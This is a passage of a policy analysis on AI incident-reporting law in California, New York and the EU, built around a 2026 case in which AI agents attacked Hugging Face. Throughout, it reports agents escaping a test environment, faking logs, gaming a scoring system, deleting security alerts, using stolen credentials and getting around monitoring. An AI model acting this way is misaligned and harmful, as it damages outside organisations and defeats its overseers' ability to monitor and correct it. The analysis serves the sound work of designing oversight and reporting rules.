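The act doesn't specify the baseline for measuring an increase in risk. If the baseline is what the developer already believed, a company that had rated its model as very dangerous could say that the attack didn't raise its estimate of the risk, while a company that had thought the same model harmless would have more to report. If the baseline is the risk from earlier models, the first company would find it harder to avoid reporting.

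### What California's officials decided

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified about the attack on 10 August. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), he described recent "AI misalignment events" in which systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta entered real businesses' systems without human direction. He acknowledged that the state knew about these events because the companies had chosen to disclose them.

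Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether the Office's reporting portal had received any reports. Snow didn't give a number. He said the Office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

He didn't explain which part of the definition the attack failed to meet. Bauer-Kahan then listed the thresholds as she understood them: computing power, spending, deaths or injuries, and financial damage. Neither mentioned deception. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's background paper for the hearing, also described reportable incidents only in terms of harm. The Office may have considered and rejected the fourth category, but its testimony doesn't show this. METR had not yet published its evidence about the faked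 logs when Snow testified.

A spokesperson for the Office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is reasonable for an incident like the theft of payroll records, which has nothing to do with how the company's models behave. But it is a weak reason for leaving out this attack, because the company's own models carried it out.

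Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, became more critical over the summer. In July he told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong, but by September he was telling Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack because it offered several ways to trigger a report. Wiener was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in being proved right.

His claim is plausible, since SB 1047's definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously without a user's request and didn't require deception. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection about the scale of the risk.

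### What a mandatory report would have added

Voluntary disclosures brought out the main facts over about two months.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent has broken into its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models entered three organisations' systems during tests |
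| 5 August | A report to California would have been due by this date if the attack had qualified and OpenAI had discovered it on 21 July |
| Late August | METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, publish their findings |
| September | Reuters links OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May |

By 5 August, the public already knew more than California would have learned from the four items in a report to the state. Arnold and Llerena list many questions that such a report could leave unanswered. For example, officials might not learn from it how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how soon OpenAI noticed, or whether the company had seen earlier warning signs.

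Publicity also led to discoveries that a confidential report might not have. Kyla Guru, a cyber threats policy manager at Anthropic, told the August hearing that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted Anthropic to review about 141,000 of its own test logs. Anthropic found the three intrusions in that review. The reporting section, as published on Counsel Stack, lets the Office share incident reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it doesn't list rival developers. If OpenAI had told only the Office, Anthropic might therefore never have checked.

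The public learned about the attack partly because the victim was a technology company that noticed the intrusion and announced it. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, according to Mission Local. The public learned about the German website only through the press. Even METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI handled the warning signs. A mandatory report would be most useful when a victim doesn't notice the attack or has a reason to keep quiet, because people outside the developer might otherwise never find out.

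The Office's first yearly report on incidents is due on 1 January 2027 under the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The report may finally show whether developers have filed anything, a question Bauer-Kahan raised.

### The same attack under EU rules

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. An incident or malfunction of an AI system counts if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

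- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Unlike the fourth American category, this definition does not require deception or increased catastrophic risk, and it does not exempt behaviour that a test was designed to elicit. The developer would therefore gain less by arguing about its model's intent.

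The Hugging Face attack still doesn't fit easily. Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure, and it shut the intrusion down. One could argue that the attack seriously harmed property, but there is little public evidence of damage. If the agents exposed personal data, the attack might have breached data-protection law. At the August hearing, John Lindsay, who works on strategic security at OpenAI, said the company had found no evidence of "broad" access to Hugging Face's customer data, which doesn't rule out limited access.

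The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, provides a more direct argument for reporting. Its five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches explicitly includes cyberattacks, which suggests that a signatory must report its model's break-in at another company. The signatory could respond that the Code sets deadlines only for events that already meet the AI Act's definition, and that the Code can't expand the Act. Both readings are defensible, though the first better explains why the Code mentions cyberattacks.

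OpenAI could also object that the AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The agents ran on at least two models, one of which OpenAI hadn't released. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, became widely available on 9 July (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*), so the exemption would be harder to claim for that model. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which might include a test that ends up on another company's servers, even if nobody planned it.

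If the five-day deadline applied and OpenAI learned of its models' involvement on 21 July, it had until 26 July to report, ten days before the Californian deadline. The first report would have had to cover the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and OpenAI's response. OpenAI would then have owed updates at least every four weeks until it resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. That report must include a root-cause analysis that covers any safeguards that failed, so the EU would have received answers to many of Arnold and Llerena's questions.

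Even if the attack wasn't a serious incident, it may have undermined the safety case for GPT-5.6 Sol enough that OpenAI had to update its Model Report.

It is unclear whether OpenAI reported anything to the European AI Office. According to KQED, a company spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, which may or may not have included the AI Office. The AI Office must protect confidential information, so its silence would be weak evidence that it had received nothing. The reporting duty applied in July, but the Commission couldn't yet fine a developer for breaching it.

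### How the definition affects framing

A developer can describe an event in several ways that help it avoid filing a report in California, often without saying anything false.

The developer can describe the event as part of an evaluation. Because it writes the test plan, it largely decides what the test was designed to elicit. Suppose two companies run the same hacking test. One says the test measures hacking skill, while the other adds "and any attempts to evade our monitoring". If both models then fake their logs, the second company has a much better claim to the exclusion. The act doesn't require developers to record a test's purpose beforehand, so a company could also broaden the description afterwards.

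The exclusion makes sense because researchers often try to provoke deception to study it, and the state would learn little from a report of every success. For example, when GPT-5.3-Codex deleted security alerts in an exercise about evading defences, OpenAI could reasonably have treated the episode as part of the test.

A developer can also deny that the event shows any increase in risk. At the August hearing, Lindsay said that three unusual conditions together made the Hugging Face attack possible and that they didn't represent normal use of OpenAI's models. This is useful for customers to know, but it also supports the argument that the attack provides little evidence about catastrophic risk. In the same testimony, Lindsay called the attack an example of how AI can now let attackers carry out entire cyberattacks autonomously, which supports the opposite conclusion. He declined to say how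 the law would classify the attack before OpenAI had finished its investigation.

Guru stressed that Claude had not broken out of a sandbox. An outside evaluator had left internet access open, which she described as a miscommunication between Anthropic and its vendor. That is an important difference from OpenAI's case. But she also said that Claude had realised it was online, despite being told it wasn't, and had then entered three organisations' systems. A report that mentioned only the faulty set-up would be accurate but would leave out the misalignment finding.

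A developer can also avoid a report by not investigating enough to learn whether the event qualifies. Evidence of deception may be hard to find in a model's logs. Lindsay said that OpenAI's outside advisers were helping it go through billions of agent actions. A less thorough company could fix the hole in its test environment, restart its work and never find the faked entries. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from the discovery of a critical safety incident, so the clock might never start for that company.

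Arnold and Llerena argue that reporting should come before any finding of deception or increased risk, because officials need a report to find out whether an event involved either. New York's deadline can start from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so a developer there can't ignore what it already knows, though it can still avoid learning more.

Developers also have reason to avoid filing a report as a precaution. The report must explain why the incident qualifies, so a developer relying on the fourth category would have to write that its model had shown materially increased catastrophic risk. The Office could share that statement with other state agencies, and a company facing lawsuits would be reluctant to put it in writing. The maximum penalty for failing to report a qualifying incident is $1 million, which may be less than the company fears losing in court.

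### The case for a narrow trigger

A broad trigger could overwhelm the officials who receive the reports. Suppose a developer's agents carry out a million internal tasks a month and switch off their logging tool in 12 of every 1,000. If each case required a report, the developer would file 12,000 a month, and officials could easily miss a serious one. This is a strong argument against requiring reports of every act of disobedience, but a much weaker one against requiring them when agents break into other organisations' systems, which should be far rarer.

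Another objection is that SB 53 would make developers spend time and resources on hypothetical risks instead of demonstrable harms. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, made this complaint about the bill as a whole, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). A report with four short items takes little work to write, although the investigation behind it may take a lot. The Hugging Face attack also makes it harder to call the risk of losing control of an agent hypothetical.

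A broad trigger might also discourage testing, for the reasons Polinsky and Shavell's analysis suggests. Anthropic had no evident legal duty to search its old logs. If every discovery led to a report, a subpoena and bad press, other companies might not search theirs. Arnold and Llerena accept that reporting rules can have this effect when a company is free to skip the assessment that would trigger a report. They propose setting minimum requirements for assessments and letting companies submit some findings in anonymised or aggregated form.

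The harm-based categories are also clearer. It may be hard to prove that a model caused a death, but people rarely disagree about whether someone died. They disagree much more about whether a model "deceived" anyone. A broader law that used similarly vague terms would require developers to report more events, but it would also give them more room to dispute what the terms cover.

### Proposals to change the trigger

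On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to SB 53, including ways to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents" like the recent hacks (CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting* (2026)). OpenAI had already called for strengthening the law.

Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November. A panel of four experts, including the law professor Gillian Hadfield and the former White House science adviser Alondra Nelson, advised on them. The proposals would expand the range of reportable incidents and cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Companies would also need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an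 emergency (Random Length News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

The broader definition matters more than the shorter deadline, because a 48-hour limit would not have applied to the Hugging Face attack if the attack still didn't qualify as a reportable incident. With both changes, if OpenAI discovered the attack on 21 July, it would have had to report it by 23 July, but it would have known little by then about how its agents had coordinated or what they had hidden.

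Arnold and Llerena favor looser deadlines. They want fast reports for the few incidents that need an urgent response from law enforcement, and think companies could have more time to report events like the Hugging Face attack. Where a rapid report would hinder containment, they suggest a simple notice first and a fuller account later. This would fit well with a 48-hour deadline, as long as the fuller account was compulsory. Otherwise, the state might never receive a correction to the company's first description of an event.

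They would also change what triggers a report. Deception or loss of control would be enough by itself, but developers would also report other events likely to change what governments or the public believe about the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced biological or cyber capabilities, and failures of safety or security. This would almost certainly cover the Hugging Face attack. But the developer would still decide what was unexpected, and it could say that it had expected the behaviour.

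If observable events triggered reporting, it would depend less on how the developer explains an incident. For example, a law could require a report whenever a model enters an outside organisation's systems without permission, or reaches the internet from an environment that was supposed to be offline. OpenAI's attack and Anthropic's three intrusions would all qualify, whether the company blamed the model or the set-up. But a list of specific events would miss kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to include. Arnold and Llerena therefore want regulators to have the power to revise the rules as they learn more.

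The definition of a frontier model may also need to change. Guru told the hearing that one of the models in Anthropic's incidents was not a frontier model, and she questioned whether the computing threshold was still right. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving less powerful models.

California's legislators can introduce new bills when they return on 7 December. New York's office may be able to act sooner by using its rule-making power. California's Office of Emergency Services lacks that power, but it can accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard in place of its own.

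## Confidential filings and who checks them

Officials receive incident reports only after something has gone wrong. They routinely receive findings through two other confidential filings, California's internal-use summaries and the EU Code's Model Reports. If developers fit their wording to the audience, these filings should be franker than a system card, at least where officials can check them.

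### California's internal-use summaries

According to the California Office of Emergency Services' web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a large frontier developer must send the office a summary of "any assessment" it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that it sets in writing.

The act doesn't prescribe what a summary contains, so a summary needn't name a test or give a failure rate. A developer that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. The developer in the logging example might comply by writing, "We assessed our internal coding agents and consider the risk of losing control of them to be low," without mentioning the 12 runs.

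Few people will read the summaries, because the Office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). SB 53 allows officials to pass on incident reports and reports from employees, but not the summaries. The Office's yearly report to the Legislature covers only incidents, so the public won't even get anonymised totals from the summaries.

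Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected even after legislators replaced publication of these assessments with a confidential summary. They called the quarterly schedule unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal the filings from the Office. The committee thought the summaries were particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge well before release.

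The Hugging Face attack supports the committee's argument. The main model behind it was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, so no transparency report was due.

If a developer files at the end of each quarter, an assessment from 1 July may not reach the state until 30 September. But a fixed schedule gives developers less reason to rush an assessment in the weeks before a release, a point Arnold and Llerena credit to METR and other evaluators.

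### Model Reports in the European Union

A Model Report gives officials far more information than a Californian summary. The Code requires a signatory to include the evaluation results, its case for the model's safety, and an explanation of how it intends the model to behave, including which principles the model should follow and how it should rank conflicting instructions. Officials can recognise a misalignment finding by comparing those intentions with the test results. A Californian summary need not explain the intended behaviour.

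The signatory must also attach any available reports from outside evaluators, in a way that lets those evaluators control the publication of their findings. Commission staff read the Model Report under the AI Act's confidentiality rules, and the public is entitled to at most a summary. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

The Code's duty generally applies to models that companies put on the European market, so the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack would probably not have needed its own Model Report. European officials receive detailed filings about models on the market, while California's officials receive filings about internal models that can contain as little detail as the developer likes.

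Even a detailed filing takes work to check. In the logging example, an official who read the five random transcripts that the Code guarantees would have only about a 6% chance of seeing at least one of the 12 bad runs. To have a 90% chance, the official would have to read about 175 transcripts.

### Whether confidentiality buys candour

Developers have fewer reasons to soften a finding when a filing is confidential. They can tell an official exactly how a model got around its monitoring without revealing the method to attackers, and they can admit doubts without the press reporting them.

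But confidential filing also allows a developer to give two accounts of the same events. It might tell the Office that its agent disabled a monitor in 12 of 1,000 tasks, and tell customers that the agent is occasionally overeager. Neither statement is false, and nobody outside the Office would know that they differ.

The allegations in California's lawsuit against OpenAI are mixed evidence on whether companies are more candid with regulators than with the public. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted more losses of control to the Attorney General's office than it did publicly, which would mean officials got the franker account. But the state also complains that OpenAI's answers to its subpoenas revealed little, which suggests that confidentiality doesn't guarantee candour. OpenAI denies stonewalling.

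A developer can therefore be candid with officials while giving the public a less frank account. The arrangement is worth having if officials use the franker account to do something the public would want, such as correcting a misleading system card. If they only file it away, the developer has secured their silence by writing a short memo.

Confidentiality is also less complete in New York. The Department of Financial Services may share internal-use summaries with other government bodies, including the state's Attorney General, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A developer's lawyers will presumably draft a New York summary as though a prosecutor might read it. Most companies would rather write one summary than two, so their California summaries may become more guarded too once New York's law takes effect.

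The vetoed SB 1047, as the committee describes it, would instead have required developers to give the public and the Attorney General the same redacted records, and would have let the Attorney General demand the unredacted copies. Redactions can hide a great deal, but they at least show readers that something is missing. With two separately written documents, the public can't see where they differ.

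Confidential filings also exclude most of the people who could interpret them. Arnold and Llerena note that employees of OpenAI and its competitors, academics and online sceptics raised many of the useful questions about the Hugging Face attack. They accept that companies need clear assurances about trade secrets, but they find it confusing that some states restrict sharing of internal-use assessments. These assessments may be the most likely source of information relevant to national security. They think the federal government will often have to act on such information, and that a summary is much less useful to it "if locked away in a state agency in Illinois".

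### What each agency can do with a filing

Polinsky and Shavell assumed in their analysis of disclosure duties that the authorities can sometimes find out what a company knows. An official who receives only a summary can check whether it arrived and whether it contradicts the system card. To judge whether "low risk" was a fair description, the official needs the test results and the skill to interpret them, and also needs some way to act if the description was wrong.

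| | California: Office of Emergency Services | New York: new office in the Department of Financial Services | EU: AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine confidential filing | Internal-use summaries | Internal-use summaries, from 2027 | Model Reports |
| Can it demand the underlying evidence? | Not under SB 53, though the Attorney General can issue subpoenas | It could add reporting duties by rule | Yes, and the Commission can demand access to the model |
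| Can it pass the filing on? | SB 53 gives no express permission | Yes, to other government bodies | Within EU confidentiality rules |
| Who can penalise a misleading filing? | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |

In California, only the Attorney General can seek a penalty for a misleading summary, but the act doesn't clearly allow the Office to show him the summary. A court might decide that his staff have a "need to know", but until one does, Office staff who notice a problem may be unable to discuss the document with him.

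It is also hard for anyone else to tell whether the system works. At the hearing in August, Bauer-Kahan, the chair of the committee that handled the bill, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported. Under the default schedule, each large developer with an assessment to report should have filed at least twice by then, but she apparently had no way of knowing whether they had.

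New York's office starts with more resources. The Department of Financial Services has enforced cybersecurity rules for almost a decade, and large developers must pay the new office's running costs in proportion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*. Although developers fund the office, they can't choose a more lenient regulator. The office's yearly report can include anything the department considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so New York could tell the public something about the summaries that California can't.

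Davis Wright Tremaine already suggests that developers consider negotiating less frequent filings with the office. How readily the office agrees will be an early sign of how much information it wants from developers.

The European Commission has the strongest powers. If a developer answers a formal request for information inadequately, the Commission can run its own evaluation of the model, with access to the source code if necessary. But the AI Act doesn't require the Commission to announce its requests, so the public may not hear of them. Article 78(5) also allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality agreement. Arnold and Llerena want the United States to arrange this kind of sharing, which could mean that American officials get information about American models from the Commission.

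Staffing may limit these checks more than the law does. When the Commission set up the AI Office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff to cover all of its work on AI, from research funding to standards. The inquiry by METR and Redwood Research into a single incident took three specialists six days on OpenAI's premises and roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and they still called their answers preliminary.

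Supporters of SB 53 describe its approach as "trust but verify". According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, this means that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. The phrase describes the act's aim better than its treatment of internal-use summaries, because SB 53 gives the Office no power to ask for the tests behind them. Singer and colleagues call the act a first step, and say that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

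They also argue that choices the state makes now, such as how detailed a framework must be and how officials sort incident reports, will shape its risk management for years. This seems right, and it applies to the summaries too. If nobody objects to two-paragraph filings in the first year, that length will become the norm.

The report's contributors show how few qualified people there are. One of the writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the state working group that first set out the "trust but verify" approach and is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. One adviser has moved to OpenAI. They finished their work on the report before these moves, and the moves are no reason to dismiss it. But officials who check developers' filings may have previously worked with the people who wrote them.

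### Outside auditors

Auditors could do the checking that agencies lack the staff to do, but legislators have often removed audit requirements from their bills. New York dropped one from the RAISE Act, much as California did from SB 53. Illinois kept one in SB 315, which requires yearly audits from 2028. The EU Code requires signatories to use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the signatory searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified.

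In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 sets up a framework for "independent verification organizations" that can assess AI systems for safety. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. The recommendations he released in November would go further by requiring developers to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, Random Length News reports.

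Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that his September order had also asked for advice on having these organisations verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file under state law. If this verification covered the internal-use summaries, a qualified reviewer would compare each summary with the tests before it reached the Office.

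Auditors have their own reasons to soften a finding. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Bauer-Kahan said evaluators had told her they had to be careful because they wanted companies to let them back in. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, as CalMatters reported.

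Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop around for the rating they wanted. She suggests that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. This would ease the financial pressure on evaluators. But METR already has a policy of refusing payment for assessments like the one it did at OpenAI, and its staff still feel pressure because they depend on the company for access to its models and records.

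Newsom's advisers propose licensing auditors, revoking the licences of those who aren't independent enough, and considering whether state officials should assign auditors to evaluations. Assigning auditors addresses the access problem more directly than pooled funding, because an auditor who wrote a harsh report could still expect more work.

Bauer-Kahan worries that voluntary testing can be a performance to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements would prevent that. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, replies that companies tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law, and that assessors then struggle to win support for deeper changes. Both could be right, since a legal duty would probably improve the worst audits while giving the more open companies less reason to do more than the law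 requires.

### The terms of the inquiry at OpenAI

More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking AI companies to rely on evaluators who keep full editorial control, among other conditions. METR and Redwood's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, published a few weeks earlier, did not meet that standard. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about its terms, so readers can see how those terms affected the findings.

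OpenAI was generous in some respects. It gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' unedited reasoning. The investigators had planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps they had pointed out in the data.

But OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded the earlier incidents during training, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. It also excluded what happened next, when agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents eventually gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud systems. The investigators also did not examine how OpenAI had conducted its own investigation or how it planned to prevent another attack.

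Within those limits, they answered seven questions:

1. Which models were involved, and were any of them not meant for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. Did the nature of the hacking test contribute to the misbehaviour?
4. What did the agents do, and in what order?
5. Did they collaborate?
6. What was their reasoning?
7. Did they try to conceal what they were doing?

These are good questions about the agents and the test, but none covers what OpenAI's staff knew or what they should have done about it. Even with evidence that a manager had ignored a warning, the inquiry could reach conclusions only about matters such as whether 700 agents joined an attack.

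On 26 June, according to the report's timeline, agents gained full control of an internal system that supplies them with software packages. On 4 July, they used it so heavily that it failed, and OpenAI opened a security investigation, paused some evaluations and replaced the system. OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July. The agents set up a new message board the next day and were attacking Hugging Face by 11 July. The seven questions did not include the obvious one of whether OpenAI should have restarted so soon. Nathan Calvin told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but that their report hardly touched on OpenAI's "organizational failures".

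The scope also limited what the report could say about causes. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they organised so readily, but the report could not investigate this. It therefore vividly describes agents discovering one another, including one that reacted with "OH MY GOD!", but has no finding on how far OpenAI had taught them to work together. Nothing in the report is false, but it makes the models look more alarming and the company less responsible for their behaviour.

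In its own report, OpenAI admitted that its monitoring had failed and that some early signals could have led to a quicker response (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR and Redwood did not see that report before publication and had no mandate to confirm it. OpenAI says it engaged CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, and other advisers to validate key findings. Independent researchers therefore investigated the models, while OpenAI and advisers it had engaged investigated the company's own conduct.

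OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI cited intellectual property and allowed only 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

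METR acknowledged that its judgement calls during drafting and redaction were influenced by wanting to keep good relations with companies and to avoid deterring others from inviting investigators in. It stood by its substantive claims and said OpenAI had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. There is no reason to doubt the facts in the report, but the disclosed influence was on emphasis and tone, which are the usual sources of spin in a truthful document.

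The investigators' tools were a less deliberate influence. The investigators had too many transcripts to read, so they gave much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-sounding description, and the model's write-up did not make clear that the agent's actions were malicious and deceptive. METR warned that its anecdotes might be too charitable to the agents as a result, or exaggerate how impressive they were. An agency that receives thousands of transcripts would also have to choose between reading only a few and trusting a model to read the rest.

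People who summarised the inquiry left out most of these qualifications. OpenAI's blog post called it an "independent investigation of model alignment issues", which describes the subject accurately but omits who chose that subject. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, gave the period OpenAI had set as 7 to 13 July, and Forlini gave the same dates. The investigators had concentrated on those dates, but they omit the 11 days that included the first break-in and the outage. Greenblatt was one of the three investigators, so this was probably shorthand.

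Even so, the public learned more than it would have from OpenAI alone. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already generate the answers to the test and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring system worked so that they could fool it, whereas many news reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained records that agents had falsified, though only on a small scale. OpenAI's report, by contrast, contains almost no verbatim reasoning from the models, which the commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes.

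A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticized OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access to AI companies that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US plane crashes, has to airlines. METR's proposal is milder. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and, ideally, to have independent researchers investigate the root causes of the most serious ones.

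Under California's proposal, officials would choose the evaluators instead of the company. This would have changed little in this case unless the officials had also set the dates and written the questions.

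## Whistleblower protection

Auditors and officials mostly work from what a developer gives them, while the developer's employees may have read the test results, the internal debate over how to describe them, and the published version. Laws that protect employees who report a problem make it more likely that outsiders will learn when the internal and public accounts differ, though these laws don't regulate how a company words its findings.

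### How the risk of exposure affects wording

Suppose a developer expects to gain $5 million by playing down a finding, because its launch then goes ahead without awkward questions, but would lose $50 million in customers and legal costs if the internal version came out later. Playing down the finding is profitable on average only if the chance of exposure is below 10%. At 5%, the expected loss is $2.5 million, which is less than the gain. If protected reporting raises the chance to 25%, the expected loss is $12.5 million, and the developer does better to describe the finding plainly.

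Whistleblower protection deters a developer only if exposure is expensive. If the only risk were SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation, the expected loss would rise from $50,000 to $250,000, still far below the gain. Most of the deterrence has to come from lost customers, bad publicity and other laws.

The chance of exposure also depends on how many people know. If ten employees know about the finding and each independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is about 5%. For that combined chance to reach 25%, each employee's chance has to rise to about 2.8%. The developer could then bring the combined chance back below 6% by letting only two people see the results.

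A developer could also make the internal memo as bland as the press release, leaving no discrepancy for anyone to expose. Either response would be displacement, this time into the company's own files. Either would also deprive engineers of the clear descriptions they need to fix problems, which probably limits how far most developers would go.

### Whom SB 53 protects

SB 53's new protections cover employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to the text in AGORA's archive. A researcher who tests whether a model evades control clearly qualifies, but a product engineer who notices the same behaviour by chance may not. The communications manager who rewrote the summary probably doesn't qualify either, although that person may know the most about how the wording changed.

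In the example, suppose the act covers only three of the ten employees who know. If each covered employee's chance of reporting rises to 2.8% and the others' stays at 0.5%, the total chance of exposure is about 11%, and the expected loss is $5.7 million, barely more than the $5 million gain.

Legislators removed contractors from the bill shortly before it passed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that this excluded third parties such as auditors and red-teamers, who attack or provoke a model to find its flaws. These third parties often know about misalignment findings and already have commercial reasons to describe them tactfully.

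### What employees can report, and to whom

A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows one of two things:

- the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk
- the developer has violated SB 53's rules on transparency

An employee who turns out to be wrong is still protected, as long as the belief was reasonable. The whistleblower rules also apply to dangers from a frontier developer's smaller models, which the act's reporting duties don't cover.

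The danger test is still demanding. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) criticises SB 53 for protecting safety disclosures only when the risk reaches the threshold for a catastrophe. That objection to the danger test is fair, but it leaves out the protection for reporting violations, which is more useful against spin. An employee can report a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or a failure to follow the company's framework, without showing that anyone is in danger.

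The state working group whose advice shaped SB 53 had noted that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. SB 53 makes it illegal for large developers to violate their own safety frameworks, but it binds them only to the commitments those frameworks contain. A company that writes a vague framework therefore leaves its employees with fewer violations they can safely report.

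The act protects disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't list the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the incident reports. Employees can also use the Attorney General's existing hotline, which must keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review.

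SB 53 exempts employee reports to the Attorney General from public-records requests, so the public may not see them. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the employee reports he has reviewed. An employee could therefore expose a misleading system card to the state while its readers still believe it, unless the Attorney General sues or persuades the company to correct it.

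### Internal channels and remedies

Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use it, and the company must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and response. The company must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director accused in the report.

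Anonymous internal reporting could affect how developers word their findings even if nobody goes to the state. Once an executive has read a researcher's objection that a system card is misleading, the developer will find it harder to claim that repeating the statement was reasonable and in good faith. But executives may not hear of the objection until a quarterly briefing after the launch, and an anonymous researcher is easy to identify when only two people have seen the test results.

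Frontier developers must tell covered employees about their rights, either through a permanent workplace notice or in writing each year. They can't use a contract or policy to stop these employees from making protected disclosures, but confidentiality agreements otherwise remain lawful.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. The employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Shifting the burden of proof helps employees because employers rarely write down that they dismissed someone for complaining.

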